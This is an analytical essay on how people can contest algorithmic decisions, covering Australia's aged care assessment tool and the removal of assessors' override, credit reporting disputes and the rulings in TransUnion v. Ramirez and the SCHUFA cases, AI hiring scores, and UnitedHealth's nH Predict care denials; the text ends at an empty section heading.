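An override would let the assessor or delegate replace the algorithm's result. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to have this power. Lynda Henderson, a consultant in the group that worked on the tool's design, says the group meant the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, shows that officials agreed on a short explanation of the legal position in mid-October 2025. According to this explanation, the new Act required delegates to set funding levels by the criteria, methods or procedures prescribed in the rules, which for Support at Home meant using the algorithm.

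The department then prepared an email for 31 October, the day before the program began, to announce a new edition of the assessment manual. Staff could still override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a move into residential care. They were not to use it to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from 3 to 4. The talking points for telephone calls to assessment organisations presented this as a clarification.

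HelloCare says the department removed the override power without announcing it. The papers suggest that the department planned to tell the assessment organisations, but only on the eve of the change. According to Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates beforehand.

The restriction comes from the Act and its rules, so rewriting the manual would not be enough to lift it. This also makes the tool harder to challenge than Robodebt, whose calculation had no legal basis, because the law can require a funding level that is clinically wrong.

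### What a new assessment can correct

Whether a review helps depends on where the mistake is. In the invented cases below, three people need level 6, but the tool has put each of them at level 4.

| Person | Cause of the mistake | Result of a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Edith | The assessor recorded that she can shower alone, but she can't | Level 6 |
| Frank | The answers are right, but the rules take no account of how fast his illness is advancing | Level 4 again |
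| Grace | Careful assessors differ on how to score her confusion | Level 4 or level 6, depending on the assessor |

Edith's review works because a second assessor corrects the answer and the algorithm then recalculates her result. Grace's result is arbitrary because it depends on which assessor she gets. If half of all assessors would score her at level 6, one new assessment gives her a 50 per cent chance of reaching it, and a second raises that to 75 per cent. Frank can ask for as many assessments as he likes, but his chance of winning is zero. By the rule in the first section, lowering the cost of a review would not make it worthwhile for him.

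All three would also lose time by disputing the result. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to ANAO. If a new assessment took that long, Edith would spend nearly two more months with too little help. For someone like Frank, the delay could matter more than the level. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, has asked for changes so that the system does not disadvantage people whose conditions progress quickly.

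The tool attracted hundreds of complaints from families, assessors and advocacy groups between November 2025 and mid-April 2026, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Aged Care Guide later published a breakdown of formal review requests, which accounts for 541 of them:

| Outcome of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17 per cent |
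| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24 per cent |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40 per cent |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 | 19 per cent |

Of the 224 requests that ended in a ruling, 132 (59 per cent) led to a changed decision. Since reviewers cannot choose a level themselves, most of these changes probably came from new or corrected answers, as Edith's would. The changes suggest that people who object often have good reason to, but they are little evidence of whether the rules are sound. The 92 affirmed decisions are even less, because a reviewer who found Frank's answers accurate would have to affirm his level too.

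More than half of the requests never reached a ruling. Some people may have withdrawn because they got what they needed another way, and others because they were too ill or tired to go on. The 102 people without standing learned only after objecting that they were not entitled to. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, the last full financial year before the program began, so 541 requests would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of that year's total.

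The department blames wrong results on the answers assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had missed the point. If the department is right, most people with a wrong result are in Edith's position, and a new assessment is a reasonable remedy. But a new assessment would not help people in Frank's position, and nobody has published figures showing which position is more common.

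### The argument for consistency

The department defends the tool by arguing that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and fairly. Suppose a budget of 10 million dollars supports 500 people at 20,000 dollars each. If sympathetic assessors raise 100 of them to 30,000, the extra million would have paid for 50 people who are still in the queue and don't know why. Families who argue well would also tend to do better, and people with the same needs would get different amounts depending on who visited them.

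This is a good reason to control overrides, but a weaker reason to abolish them. The department could require written reasons or a second clinician's agreement, and could compare how often different assessors override the result. A rule that puts everyone with Frank's illness two levels too low is consistent, but it doesn't direct scarce money to the people who need it most.

Overrides would also help the department find faults in its rules. Each one marks a case in which a trained person who met the applicant thought the rules had failed, and a cluster around one illness would give the department reason to check how the rules treat it. The department has said that it will monitor the algorithm's results and welcomes feedback, but without overrides it depends more on complaints, which many people never make. Assessors who cannot override a level they think is too low also have a reason to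 alter their answers until the tool gives a higher one, which would distort the data the department needs to improve its rules.

### What the trials tested

The department defends the tool by citing about 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023, and says that the assessments of 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm. But Aged Care Guide reports that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout, according to evidence at the Senate hearing. Both accounts can be true, because the 2023 trial collected answers for building a classification system and did not test whether the finished algorithm gave people the right amount of help.

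The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, and its report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry found that fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria. In a trial of 22,002 assessments, that is at most about 660 people for each scale. Few people took the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were.

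Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. It did not examine the modelling, and it excluded from its scope whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also advised running such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding. The trial is reasonable evidence that the department had a lot of data to work from, but it cannot support the decision to remove the override.

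### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool in April 2026. Critics objected that the investigation would cover the complaints and not the algorithm. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

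The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, in a report published on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*. Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and current law gave them no authority to replace it. Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and the Ombudsman said it would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it.

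The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people a way to have automated decisions reviewed, explain those decisions in plain language, and make the business rules and algorithms behind them public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, 11 months after the tool began to set funding for Support at Home. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce people's results. If they can, Edith's family could enter her answers, see that the answer about showering decides her level, and ask for a review with a good idea of whether it would succeed. Frank's family would learn that his answers were right and that the fault lay in the rules. That would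 not win them a review, but an advocacy group could use it to press for better rules.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore does not show how accurate the tool is. The Ombudsman noted that the department's trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, so they do not show how accurate the current version is either.

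Measuring how often the tool is wrong would take something like Michigan's recheck of fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Clinicians would assess a random sample of older people without seeing the tool's results. Two clinicians would independently assess some of the same people, because clinicians disagree with each other and the tool's errors are hard to interpret without knowing by how much.

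### Attempts to restore the override

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, had already introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 in the Senate, and 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that the government made a concession on the tool at the start of July, but that it did not satisfy the critics. According to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has since passed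 the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

The person who started the petition has a partner with a brain tumour. The partner was on the third of four levels under the old system, and the tool placed them on the third of eight after a reassessment. The couple cannot afford to make up the difference, so the partner will lose the physiotherapy that keeps them walking. This is one family's account, and it does not show what level a clinician would have chosen. But the law would have prevented the assessor from raising the level even if they disagreed with it.

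The Senate Community Affairs References Committee has been examining Support at Home since 4 November 2025, three days after the program started. Its *Support at Home Program* gives the reporting date as 24 November 2026. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the aged care system, lists flaws in the tool and long waits for assessment among the problems that often speed up older people's decline (*Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry*, 2026).

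The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. How much this helps will depend on what counts as exceptional. If the tool misplaced 1 person in 20, a rate invented for illustration, 200,000 assessments would produce 10,000 wrong results, most of them ordinary. With an override, an assessor who saw that Frank's level was too low could correct it before he received a decision, whereas a separate review route would probably require someone to request a review.

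The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The review could supply the missing evidence on accuracy if the reviewers compare the tool's results with independent clinical judgements.

### Computer-guided budgets for disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, raises a similar problem. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the scheme is moving towards computer-guided planning tools that generate a person's budget after an assessment of their needs. In August 2026 parliament passed a law changing the scheme. Shortly before the vote, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the bill largely kept the cuts proposed in the May budget, which forecast savings of 37.8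 billion dollars over four years.

NDIS participants have traditionally had stronger review rights than people in aged care. Participants unhappy with their plan could ask the agency that runs the scheme to review it, and then apply to an independent tribunal. Like the tribunal in the Robodebt cases, this tribunal could replace the agency's decision with its own.

A software-generated budget can weaken that right without abolishing it. Suppose a tribunal finds that a participant needs 20 hours of help a week, but the software's budget pays for only 12. If the tribunal can order the agency to fund 20, the software's budget is only a first proposal. If the tribunal can correct the needs assessment but must accept whatever budget the software then calculates, the participant is in Frank's position whenever the error is in the calculation. Because the planned savings are large, the government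 has a reason to prefer giving the tribunal the narrower power.

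## Credit files and credit scores: the right to sue and the right to know

The Australian department behind the aged care tool holds both the assessment answers and the rules, but in lending several companies share the work. A bank reports on its customers to a credit bureau, the bureau compiles a file on each person, software turns the file into a score, and another bank uses the score to accept or refuse an application. The bank that refuses someone can blame the score, the bureau can blame the first bank's data, and the first bank may never hear of the refusal.

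### From a lender's records to a score

The three largest American credit bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. In Germany, the company SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv. A credit file typically lists a person's loans and cards, what they owe and any missed payments.

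Suppose Tom Baker, an invented borrower who has always paid on time, applies for a loan. Things can go wrong for him at four points:

| Stage | What goes wrong | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's records | His bank credits his payment to another customer and reports him as late | The bank |
| Credit file | The bureau gives him a debt that belongs to another Tom Baker | The bureau |
| Score | A programming fault produces the wrong number from a correct file | The bureau or the score's developer |
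| Decision | The file and score are sound, but he would have repaid a loan that the lender refuses | Nobody, because the lender never finds out |

An error in credit scoring can affect many people at once. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over inaccurate scores it sent to lenders during a three-week coding error in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

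The mistake in the last row is built into lending. Like an agency setting a fraud threshold, a lender weighs the risk of refusing a good borrower against the risk of accepting a bad one. If it earns 600 on a loan that is repaid and loses 4,000 on a default, it should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 87 per cent. A lender following this rule would refuse 100 applicants who each have an 86 per cent chance of repaying, even though about 86 of them would have repaid. It never learns which ones, because it lent to none of them. American law lets people dispute the facts in their file, but not a prediction based on correct facts.

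### What happens to a dispute

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, gives Americans the right to dispute inaccurate or incomplete information. If Tom finds the other Tom Baker's unpaid card debt of $3,000 in his file, the dispute runs like this:

1. He writes to the bureau or uses its website, explains that the debt is not his and encloses proof of his identity.
2. The bureau reduces the complaint to a short code, such as the one for an account that is "not his/hers", and sends it to the lender that supplied the data, known as the furnisher. It can attach his documents.
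3. The furnisher checks its records and tells the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry.
4. The bureau must finish its own reinvestigation within 30 days, or 45 if Tom sends further information during that time.
5. The bureau must correct or remove anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable, and tell Tom the result.

In principle, the burden of proof favours Tom. If the furnisher has no records of the debt, that should count against the furnisher, whereas Robodebt held missing payslips against the people it accused of owing money. But the furnisher may check only whether the entry matches its own records, which it will because another Tom Baker owes the $3,000. The code leaves out Tom's explanation that the two men have different birthdays and live in different states. If nobody reads his documents, the furnisher confirms the debt and it stays in his file.

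The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, alleges that this kind of checking was routine at Experian. According to *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, its summary of the lawsuit it filed in January 2025, Experian often just forwarded a dispute and applied the furnisher's answer, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. Fortune reports a further allegation that Experian did not accurately pass on all the relevant information. The regulator also says that deleted debts reappeared when a different company began reporting them, because Experian did not match the new entry to the old one. Someone who had won a dispute would then have to start again. Experian is contesting the case.

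A dispute costs little to file, so C in the first section's rule is low. But p, the chance of success, can also be low when the company that made the mistake decides whether it made one. If Tom loses, he can complain to the CFPB or go to court, though he can sue the furnisher over a poor investigation only if he first disputed the debt through a bureau.

### How often files are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in credit files dates from 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another federal regulator, published a study in which researchers helped 1,001 people review their files from all three bureaus. About 26 per cent found at least one mistake that might affect their score, and 21 per cent got a bureau to change something after a dispute. 13 per cent saw their score change as a result, and about 5 per cent had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a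 loan or insurance.

About four in five of the people who found such a mistake therefore got a change. The 21 per cent figure only approximates the error rate. Bureaus must delete what furnishers cannot verify, so some deleted entries may have been accurate, while other mistakes may have survived a dispute or gone unnoticed. Participants also had expert help that most people lack.

Newer figures come from complaints to the CFPB rather than from checking a sample of files for errors. The three credit bureaus gave relief, such as a correction, in nearly 25 per cent of the complaints the regulator examined for 2019, but in under 2 per cent for 2021, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB* (2022). Files can't have improved enough in two years to explain that drop. The regulator found that the bureaus often gave no substantive response, especially when they claimed that a third party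 had sent the complaint.

The share of complaints that credit bureaus resolve in consumers' favour has since fallen again. ProPublica (2026) reports that Experian's share fell from nearly 20 per cent in 2024 to less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's had roughly halved by October 2025. The bureaus reply that many complaints are illegitimate and that credit repair firms file large numbers of them for paying customers who want to remove accurate information.

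*CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that complaints to the regulator about all companies rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. But if complaints about Experian also doubled and every additional one was groundless, its rate would have fallen only from 20 per cent to about 10. The total would have had to grow twentyfold for groundless complaints alone to push the rate down to 1 per cent. A change in how Experian handles complaints more likely explains most of the drop. Like the overturn rates in Michigan, these figures cannot show how many files are wrong.

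### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report linked him to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the list, and TransUnion sold lenders an alert that marked people as a "potential match" for it. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names.

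Matching on names alone is bound to flag innocent people. If one person on the list shares a name with 2,000 innocent Americans, the software flags all 2,000. If it also compared dates of birth, and the 2,000 people's birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, each would have about a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing the listed person's date. The expected number of false matches would fall to about 0.09.

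When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent a copy without the alert, then a separate letter about the alert that left out the required summary of his rights. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar mailings. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. It sent no reports on the other 6,332 to anyone in that period. A jury awarded about $60 million, or roughly $7,300 each, and an appeals court cut the total to about $40 million, according to Wilson Sonsini (2021).

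The Supreme Court ruled five to four in June 2021 that the 6,332 class members lacked standing. The majority held that standing requires a concrete injury, even when Congress has given people a right to sue, and that every member of a class must have suffered such an injury to recover damages.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, found that defamation was the closest harm that courts had traditionally recognised. A false statement defames someone only if its author communicates it to another person. The 1,853 met this test, but the majority compared the other files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

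The plaintiffs answered that a file marking someone as a possible terrorist puts them at risk. Kavanaugh accepted that a serious risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, but held that damages require the harm to happen or the risk itself to cause some separate injury, such as distress. The plaintiffs had not shown that the 6,332 knew about the alerts. They also argued that TransUnion had probably sent many of these reports outside the seven months, but the majority said they had not met their burden of proving this at trial. Only Ramirez had standing on the claims about the defective mailings, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened theirs.

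Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with the three liberal justices, argued that courts had historically let people sue over a breach of a duty owed to them personally without proving further harm. The Act requires a bureau to take reasonable care over each person's file, so a careless bureau violates that person's own right. He added that sending out almost a quarter of the reports within seven months created enough risk to meet even the majority's standard. Justice Elena Kagan's separate dissent would have deferred to Congress as long as it could reasonably have thought that such lawsuits would help to prevent or compensate for harm. Taft's *“No Concrete Harm, No Standing” To Sue in Federal Court* notes that the Court had never before denied standing to a specific group that Congress had authorised to sue.

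The majority had reason to be wary of awarding thousands of dollars to people who may not have been harmed. But the comparison with a letter in a drawer fits a credit bureau poorly, because a bureau compiles files to sell them. If each unsent report had kept the same chance of being sent in every seven-month period, TransUnion would have sent more than half of the reports within two years. The ruling also gives bureaus less incentive to be careful, because paying 1,853 people instead of 8,185 costs 77 per cent less at the same amount per person.

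Felstiner and colleagues' account of how disputes begin explains why people who never learn of a false alert lose the most. They do not recognize it as an injury, and under *Ramirez* their ignorance also makes an injury harder to prove. They can still dispute the entry if they discover it, and state courts can set their own rules on standing, as Thomas pointed out.

### A less active regulator

A regulator can act before a false entry leads a lender to refuse anyone a loan, and the majority in *Ramirez* left the general enforcement of such laws to the government. The CFPB has done much less enforcement since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Kroll (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers?* that the agency has brought one enforcement action, which ended with a $1 penalty, and has dropped or otherwise ended dozens of earlier cases.

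Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) counts six dismissed actions that involved credit reporting, but the regulator kept its case against Experian. In October 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the latest version of the complaint, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in early 2026.

In June 2026 the CFPB changed its complaint system, citing abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. It will also stop publishing consumers' accounts of what went wrong, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Those accounts let journalists and lawyers find people with the same problem, whose small individual losses can then be combined in a joint case.

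Consumer protection lawsuits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. Suing works best for people who already know that a false report has harmed them.

### When a score counts as a decision

In Europe, the main court cases have been about what people may learn about their scores. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. People subject to them can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit bureaus argued that these rules did not apply to them because lenders made the decisions.

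A woman identified as OQ challenged that argument after a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her what her score was and how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

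The judges reasoned that any other reading could leave a person without an explanation of the score. The bureau, which could explain it, would not have to because it had not made the decision. Even if the bank had to explain it, the bank did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision also means that the bureau may produce it only under one of the law's exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, and with safeguards.

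### What a bureau has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet then sent her information, including a score, showing that her credit was very good. It said it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but this did not explain the refusal.

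An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The company provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK went back to court. An expert in that case concluded that she needed her own data, the formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had treated her consistently.

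The European judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how. They did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be clear enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The company would also have to explain any difference between the score it showed her and the assessment that led to the refusal.

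This kind of explanation resembles the advice to refused borrowers in the first section, but it can also expose a mistake. If a bureau tells Tom that he would have passed without the $3,000 debt, he learns that the other man's debt made him fail. The explanation would not show him whether the bureau had described its method truthfully, and CK had already received a misleading score. An explanation also does not prove that there was an error, a difficulty central to the Post Office Horizon convictions.

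Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret or wants to protect other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally barred access that would reveal a trade secret, but the judges held that national law cannot settle in advance how to balance access against secrecy. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on an authority or judge who can understand the model and is willing to examine it, and in CK's case the city had accepted the company's word.

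PPC Land reports that a court in Wiesbaden ruled on OQ's case in November 2025, seven years after her complaint about a 5,000-euro loan. SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96 per cent on a scale tailored to one bank's customers. The bank treated that as a significantly increased to high risk, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

The court held that SCHUFA must identify the data it used, rank the factors by their influence on her score and explain how changes would affect that score. SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the data protection authority to act but let it choose the measures, and the court allowed an appeal.

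In April 2025, before the ruling, SCHUFA had announced a simpler score with 12 criteria, down from more than 250 possible factors, and published the points for each so that people could calculate their own score. The court saw no good reason for SCHUFA to withhold an explanation of the old score when it had already promised full openness about the new one. Someone whose own total differs from SCHUFA's would have strong evidence of a mistake. vzbv's report nonetheless examines complaints about how transparent and understandable the new score is.

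Lower courts still disagree about how heavily lenders must rely on a score for it to count as an automated decision. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a court in Bamberg inferred heavy reliance partly because businesses pay for the score. A Bavarian judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) required a credit bureau to explain how much weight each piece of data carried and rejected the bureau's claim of secrecy. Another judgment in the same database held that a bureau owes no explanation where there is no automated decision, and may keep its algorithm secret.

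Austria's highest administrative court requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect, not just the possibility of one (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). As in *Ramirez*, a person whose score has not yet been used against them has a weaker claim. They can still ask to see and correct their data, since that right does not depend on a decision.

### Are hiring scores credit reports?

American job applicants are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act to see and dispute the scores that software gives them. On 20 January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software screens candidates for large employers including Microsoft and PayPal. They allege that it secretly compiled dossiers and rated each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire*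 (2026) also reports an allegation that Eightfold discarded low-ranked candidates before any person saw their applications. Eightfold disputes the claims.

The lawsuit claims that the dossiers and scores are "consumer reports", a legal category that covers more than credit. An employer who buys such a report must tell the applicant and get permission. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer must give the applicant a copy and so a chance to correct it while the job is still open. The lawsuit does not accuse the software of bias, as a separate case against the software company Workday does.

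The case depends largely on whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information about people to supply it to others, as a credit bureau does, or only provides software that employers use on their own applicants' data. The applicants allege that it also gathers social media profiles, location data and online activity, which would make it more like a credit bureau. In 2024 the CFPB said the Act could cover algorithmic hiring scores, as Built In notes, but the agency withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the applicants cannot rely on it as current policy.

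Winning would help some applicants more than others. An applicant whose dossier lists the wrong employer could prove the mistake and ask for a new score. If the software labels an applicant an "introvert", one of the labels Akin (2026) reports from the complaint, the applicant would struggle to disprove it. The Act's dispute process covers inaccurate information but not the choice of model, so it would not help an applicant with accurate data who scored 2 but might have scored 4 under an equally good model.

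The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court, where *Ramirez* applies. Applicants whose scores went to employers are in a better position than the 6,332, because another business received the information. They may still have to show that the missing notices caused them concrete harm, for example by denying them the chance to correct a mistake before an employer rejected them. If the federal court finds that they lack standing, it would normally send the case back to the state court.

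## Health insurance denials that are seldom appealed

A patient who cannot yet walk after surgery needs care straight away, even while disputing a denial. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, accusing it of using software called nH Predict to cut off such care.

Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as a publicly funded alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people. These plans cover post-acute care, meaning nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurer decides before or during treatment whether to pay for it, so a denial can end a patient's care before they have recovered.

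### From similar patients to a discharge date

The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion, developed nH Predict. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients. It then estimates how much care the patient should need, how long they will stay and when they should leave.

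An estimate of this kind can be right on average but wrong for many individuals. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 25, 30 and 40 days of care, an average of 20. If the insurer stops paying for all of them after day 20, three of them lose a total of 35 days of necessary care. A nursing home could use the average to plan its beds, but UnitedHealth promises in its contracts to pay for the care each patient needs.

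The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate as a limit. If the software predicted that a patient needed no post-acute care, it recommended denying authorisation. For patients already in a nursing home, staff had a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, staff could allow a long stay only by offsetting it with shorter ones. The plaintiffs say the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction. According to the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), patients who have spent three days in hospital are typically entitled to up to 100 days in a nursing home, but UnitedHealth's patients rarely stayed more than 14 days before their denials began.

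UnitedHealth rejects this account. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, as saying that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. Optum describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's recovery and says it shares the results with caregivers and care providers. The plaintiffs allege that staff refused to give patients and doctors the reports, calling them proprietary.

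A physician could sign every denial and still rely on the prediction. In the SCHUFA case, the European court treated a credit score as itself a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A similar test here would check how often UnitedHealth's physicians extended coverage well beyond the predicted date.

### What 0.2 per cent and 90 per cent can establish

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal against a denial, and that over 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed. They call this reversal rate the software's error rate and accuse UnitedHealth of counting on patients not to appeal.

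Neither figure comes from records of nH Predict's performance. The plaintiffs took the 0.2 per cent from an analysis of 2021 marketplace plans by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. The plaintiffs allege the 90 per cent "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but do not know first-hand. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and notes that the figure appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market.

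Even if both figures were correct, they would be almost no help in estimating how many denials are wrong. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The bounds used for Michigan's fraud findings would put the error rate between 0.18 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were right, and 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

That implies a 90 per cent error rate only if the 99,800 patients who did not appeal had cases as strong as the 200 who did. Their cases may have been weaker, though Michigan's recheck shows that decisions nobody appealed can also be wrong very often.

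The share of denials that are wrong is also different from the software's error rate. Suppose nH Predict assesses 1,000 patients, UnitedHealth denies care to 100 of them, and 90 of those denials are wrong. Then 90 per cent of the denials are wrong, but only 9 per cent of the patients assessed are wrongly denied care. Measuring the accuracy of the predictions would require comparing each predicted stay with the care the patient turned out to need.

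An independent review of randomly chosen unappealed denials would narrow the range of possible error rates most. If doctors examined 400 of them and judged 120 to be wrong, the error rate among unappealed denials would probably be between about 25 and 35 per cent. The overall rate would be almost the same, because so few people appeal. UnitedHealth's appeal figures for post-acute care would help much less. Even if its patients appealed ten times as often as the plaintiffs say, the range would still span 98 percentage points.

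### Why appeals succeed in some plans and fail in others

Most appeals in marketplace plans fail. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, 19 per cent of those they received. Customers appealed about 263,000, or 0.3 per cent, of these denials. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials, although dividing its published totals gives 63 per cent.

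In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. About 12 per cent of the denials led to an appeal, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. These figures come from Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

| Source of the figures | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
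|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiffs' allegations | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The first two rows have very different overturn rates but nearly the same bounds, because hardly anyone appeals in either case. The Medicare Advantage figures are more informative. They imply at least 300,000 wrong denials in a year, if each successful appeal corrected a mistake. But some appeals may have succeeded only because a doctor sent records missing from the original request.

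Timing probably explains part of the difference in overturn rates. The marketplace figures cover bills for treatment patients have already had, while the Medicare Advantage figures cover treatment a doctor still wants to provide. That doctor has a reason to help with the appeal and can supply medical evidence.

Insurers also deny the two kinds of request for different reasons. Of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for denying in-network claims, only 5 per cent concerned medical necessity, while 25 per cent concerned administrative problems, such as duplicate or late claims, and 13 per cent concerned services the plan excludes. A doctor's letter might change a decision about whether someone can safely go home, but it won't win an appeal about a duplicate bill.

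The marketplace figures also leave out claims that an insurer first denied but paid after someone corrected and resubmitted them. That removes many of the easiest mistakes to fix, so the disputes that reach an appeal are probably harder to win.

Insurers decide these appeals themselves, so a failed appeal does not show that the denial was right. Customers who lose can sometimes go to an independent reviewer, but they did so after only about 4 per cent of failed appeals. KFF cannot calculate how many of these customers won, because the published data omit small numbers. It cites a study of four states, where outside reviewers overturned almost half of all the denials they considered, but only 30 per cent of those for cancer genetic tests.

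### Appealing from a nursing home

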